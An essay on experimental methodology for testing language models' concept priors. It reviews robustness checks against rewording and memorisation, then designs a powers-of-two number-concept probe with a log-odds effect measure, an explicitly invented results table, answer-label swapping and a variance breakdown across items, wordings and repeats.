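A result is more convincing if it holds when the prompts are reworded. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage early in training when Pythia models choose the wrong name out of two, predicting the one that the text has already repeated. The researchers wrote 34 new prompts with varied sentence structures to check that this didn't depend on the original templates. When accuracy was lowest, the models were right in only 3 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An error this consistent in new sentences is hard to attribute to the templates.

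But stable answers can also come from memory. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), researchers changed terms in programming problems so that the usual solution should no longer apply, but models still wrote it. When the researchers deleted words from the problems, success rates collapsed only after at least 80 per cent were gone. A probe therefore needs some changes that should alter the answer as well as some that shouldn't.

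The items need to vary too. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) retests a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to interpret invented instructions of the form "x surround y after z thrice". The network succeeded on this combination in the original study, but in many of the same invented languages it failed when the researchers changed only x. Success on one item is weak evidence for a general rule, even if an experimenter repeats the item many times.

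### Which format shows the prior?

Most of the bias towards "more than" that Wang found in concept learning disappeared when the prompt stated the meaning. When OLMo-2-32B had to learn the concept, its accuracy gap shrank from 46 points at a threshold of one half to 25 points at one sixth, but the gap was never more than 5 points when the prompt stated the meaning.

A prior affects the answer only when several hypotheses are possible. If the prompt specifies that the desired quantity is "less than half", that hypothesis has a posterior of 1 whatever its prior was. The format with stated meanings therefore tests whether a model can apply the concept. A small gap in this format is compatible with a very strong prior, so these results do not correct the others.

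But Wang's prompts with 20 labelled examples don't measure the prior well either. Suppose a learner thinks that each label has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Nearly every example that fits "less than half" contradicts "more than half", so each one multiplies the odds in favour of "less than half" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After 20 examples, the factor is

9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

To remain undecided, a learner would need prior odds of about ten billion billion to one in favour of "more than half". Even if it gave each label only a 60 per cent chance of being right, it would need odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, to one. OLMo-2-32B still scored below chance on "less than half", so it probably wasn't combining a reasonable prior with the evidence.

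One example would give the prior more influence. A prompt could say that Alice has 8 of 15 boxes and that this is the desired quantity, then ask in separate conversations about 4 and 12 boxes, which are equally far from 8. A model with a prior for "more than" concepts should favour 12, and one with a prior for "less than" should favour 4. The stated format would still be a useful check that the model can apply both kinds of concept.

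### A design for one probe

To test whether a model groups the powers of two, we can tell it that a program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, including 32, then ask whether the program accepts 64. We avoid 16 as the main example because Tenenbaum's paper and later discussions use it. For comparison, we ask about 60 in a new conversation. It is also a multiple of 4 and is slightly closer to 32, so a model that relies on nearness should prefer 60.

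A model may like 64 for reasons unrelated to the example, since the number is common in writing about computers. We therefore repeat both questions with no example and with an irrelevant one. A good choice is 37, which is about as large as 32 but shares no factor with 60 or 64. Let s be the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to acceptance:

s(64 | 32) = ln [p(accept 64 | 32) / p(reject 64 | 32)]

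The effect of the example is then

effect = [s(64 | 32) − s(60 | 32)] − [s(64 | 37) − s(60 | 37)]

The table shows invented results.

| Example in the prompt | s for 64 | s for 60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 37 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.5 |

The effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the relevant example makes the odds of 64 relative to 60 about 2.7 times as high as the irrelevant one does. A third of the raw difference of 1.5 was there even with the irrelevant example. The formula doesn't use the row without an example, but that row shows where the effect comes from. Compared with that row, 32 raised the score for 64 by 1.0 and the score for 60 by only 0.1. Without that row, we couldn't rule out that 37 had lowered the score for 64 and 32 had done nothing.

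Swapping the labels cancels the effect of a preference for a particular answer letter. In half of the prompts, the model answers A for "accept" and B for "reject", and in the other half the reverse. If it favours A by 0.8 and its real score for 64 is 0.6, we observe 1.4 with one set of labels and −0.2 with the other, which average to 0.6. The swap doesn't remove the effect of caution, because a cautious model leans towards rejection whichever letter stands for it. But if caution lowers the scores for 64 and 60 by the same amount, it doesn't affect the difference between them.

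We should write about ten versions of the prompt before seeing any results, with different sentence structures and some with the numbers in words. We should also write one version that changes the right answer, for instance by adding that the program rejects everything above 50, and another in which we state that the program accepts only powers of two. If the model fails to accept 64 and reject 60 in that last version, we can learn little about its prior from its answers after the single example.

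We also need more items. The numbers 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 give 20 ordered pairs of example and target. For all of them except 4 followed by 8, we can find a comparison number that is a multiple of 4, isn't a power of two and is no further from the example than the target is. That leaves 19 items. If we ignore interactions between items and wordings, the variance of the average effect is about

σ²(items)/m + σ²(wordings)/w + σ²(repeats)/(m × w × r)

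for m items, w wordings and r repeats of each combination. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. One item in one wording, repeated 190 times, gives a standard error of 0.78. Nineteen items in ten wordings, run once each, also make 190 runs but give a standard error of 0.21. Repeats reduce only the last term, and they add nothing if the model answers deterministically, as Cui and Yu found that some models nearly do. A report should therefore give all three standard deviations, as well as the average effect and the number of wordings in which it was positive.

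Several results would count against the concept. If the model applies the rule correctly when the prompt states it, but the effect is close to zero with a small standard error, the model doesn't use that grouping here. If the effect is positive with one set of labels and negative with the other, it comes from the labels. If it is large in three wordings and absent in seven, it depends on the phrasing. The number 96 is a multiple of 32 but not a power of two, so if 32 raises the score for 96 as much as it raises the score for 64, compared with suitable neighbours, the model may be grouping multiples of 32 instead.

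If the model has only learned that 64 tends to follow 32 in a familiar sequence, the example 32 should make it much more likely to accept 64 but hardly more likely to accept 4. The effect should also be much weaker in reverse, from 64 to 32. If the model instead groups all powers of two together, the example 32 should make it more likely to accept 4 as well. A low overall acceptance rate would not count against the concept, since it may only reflect caution.
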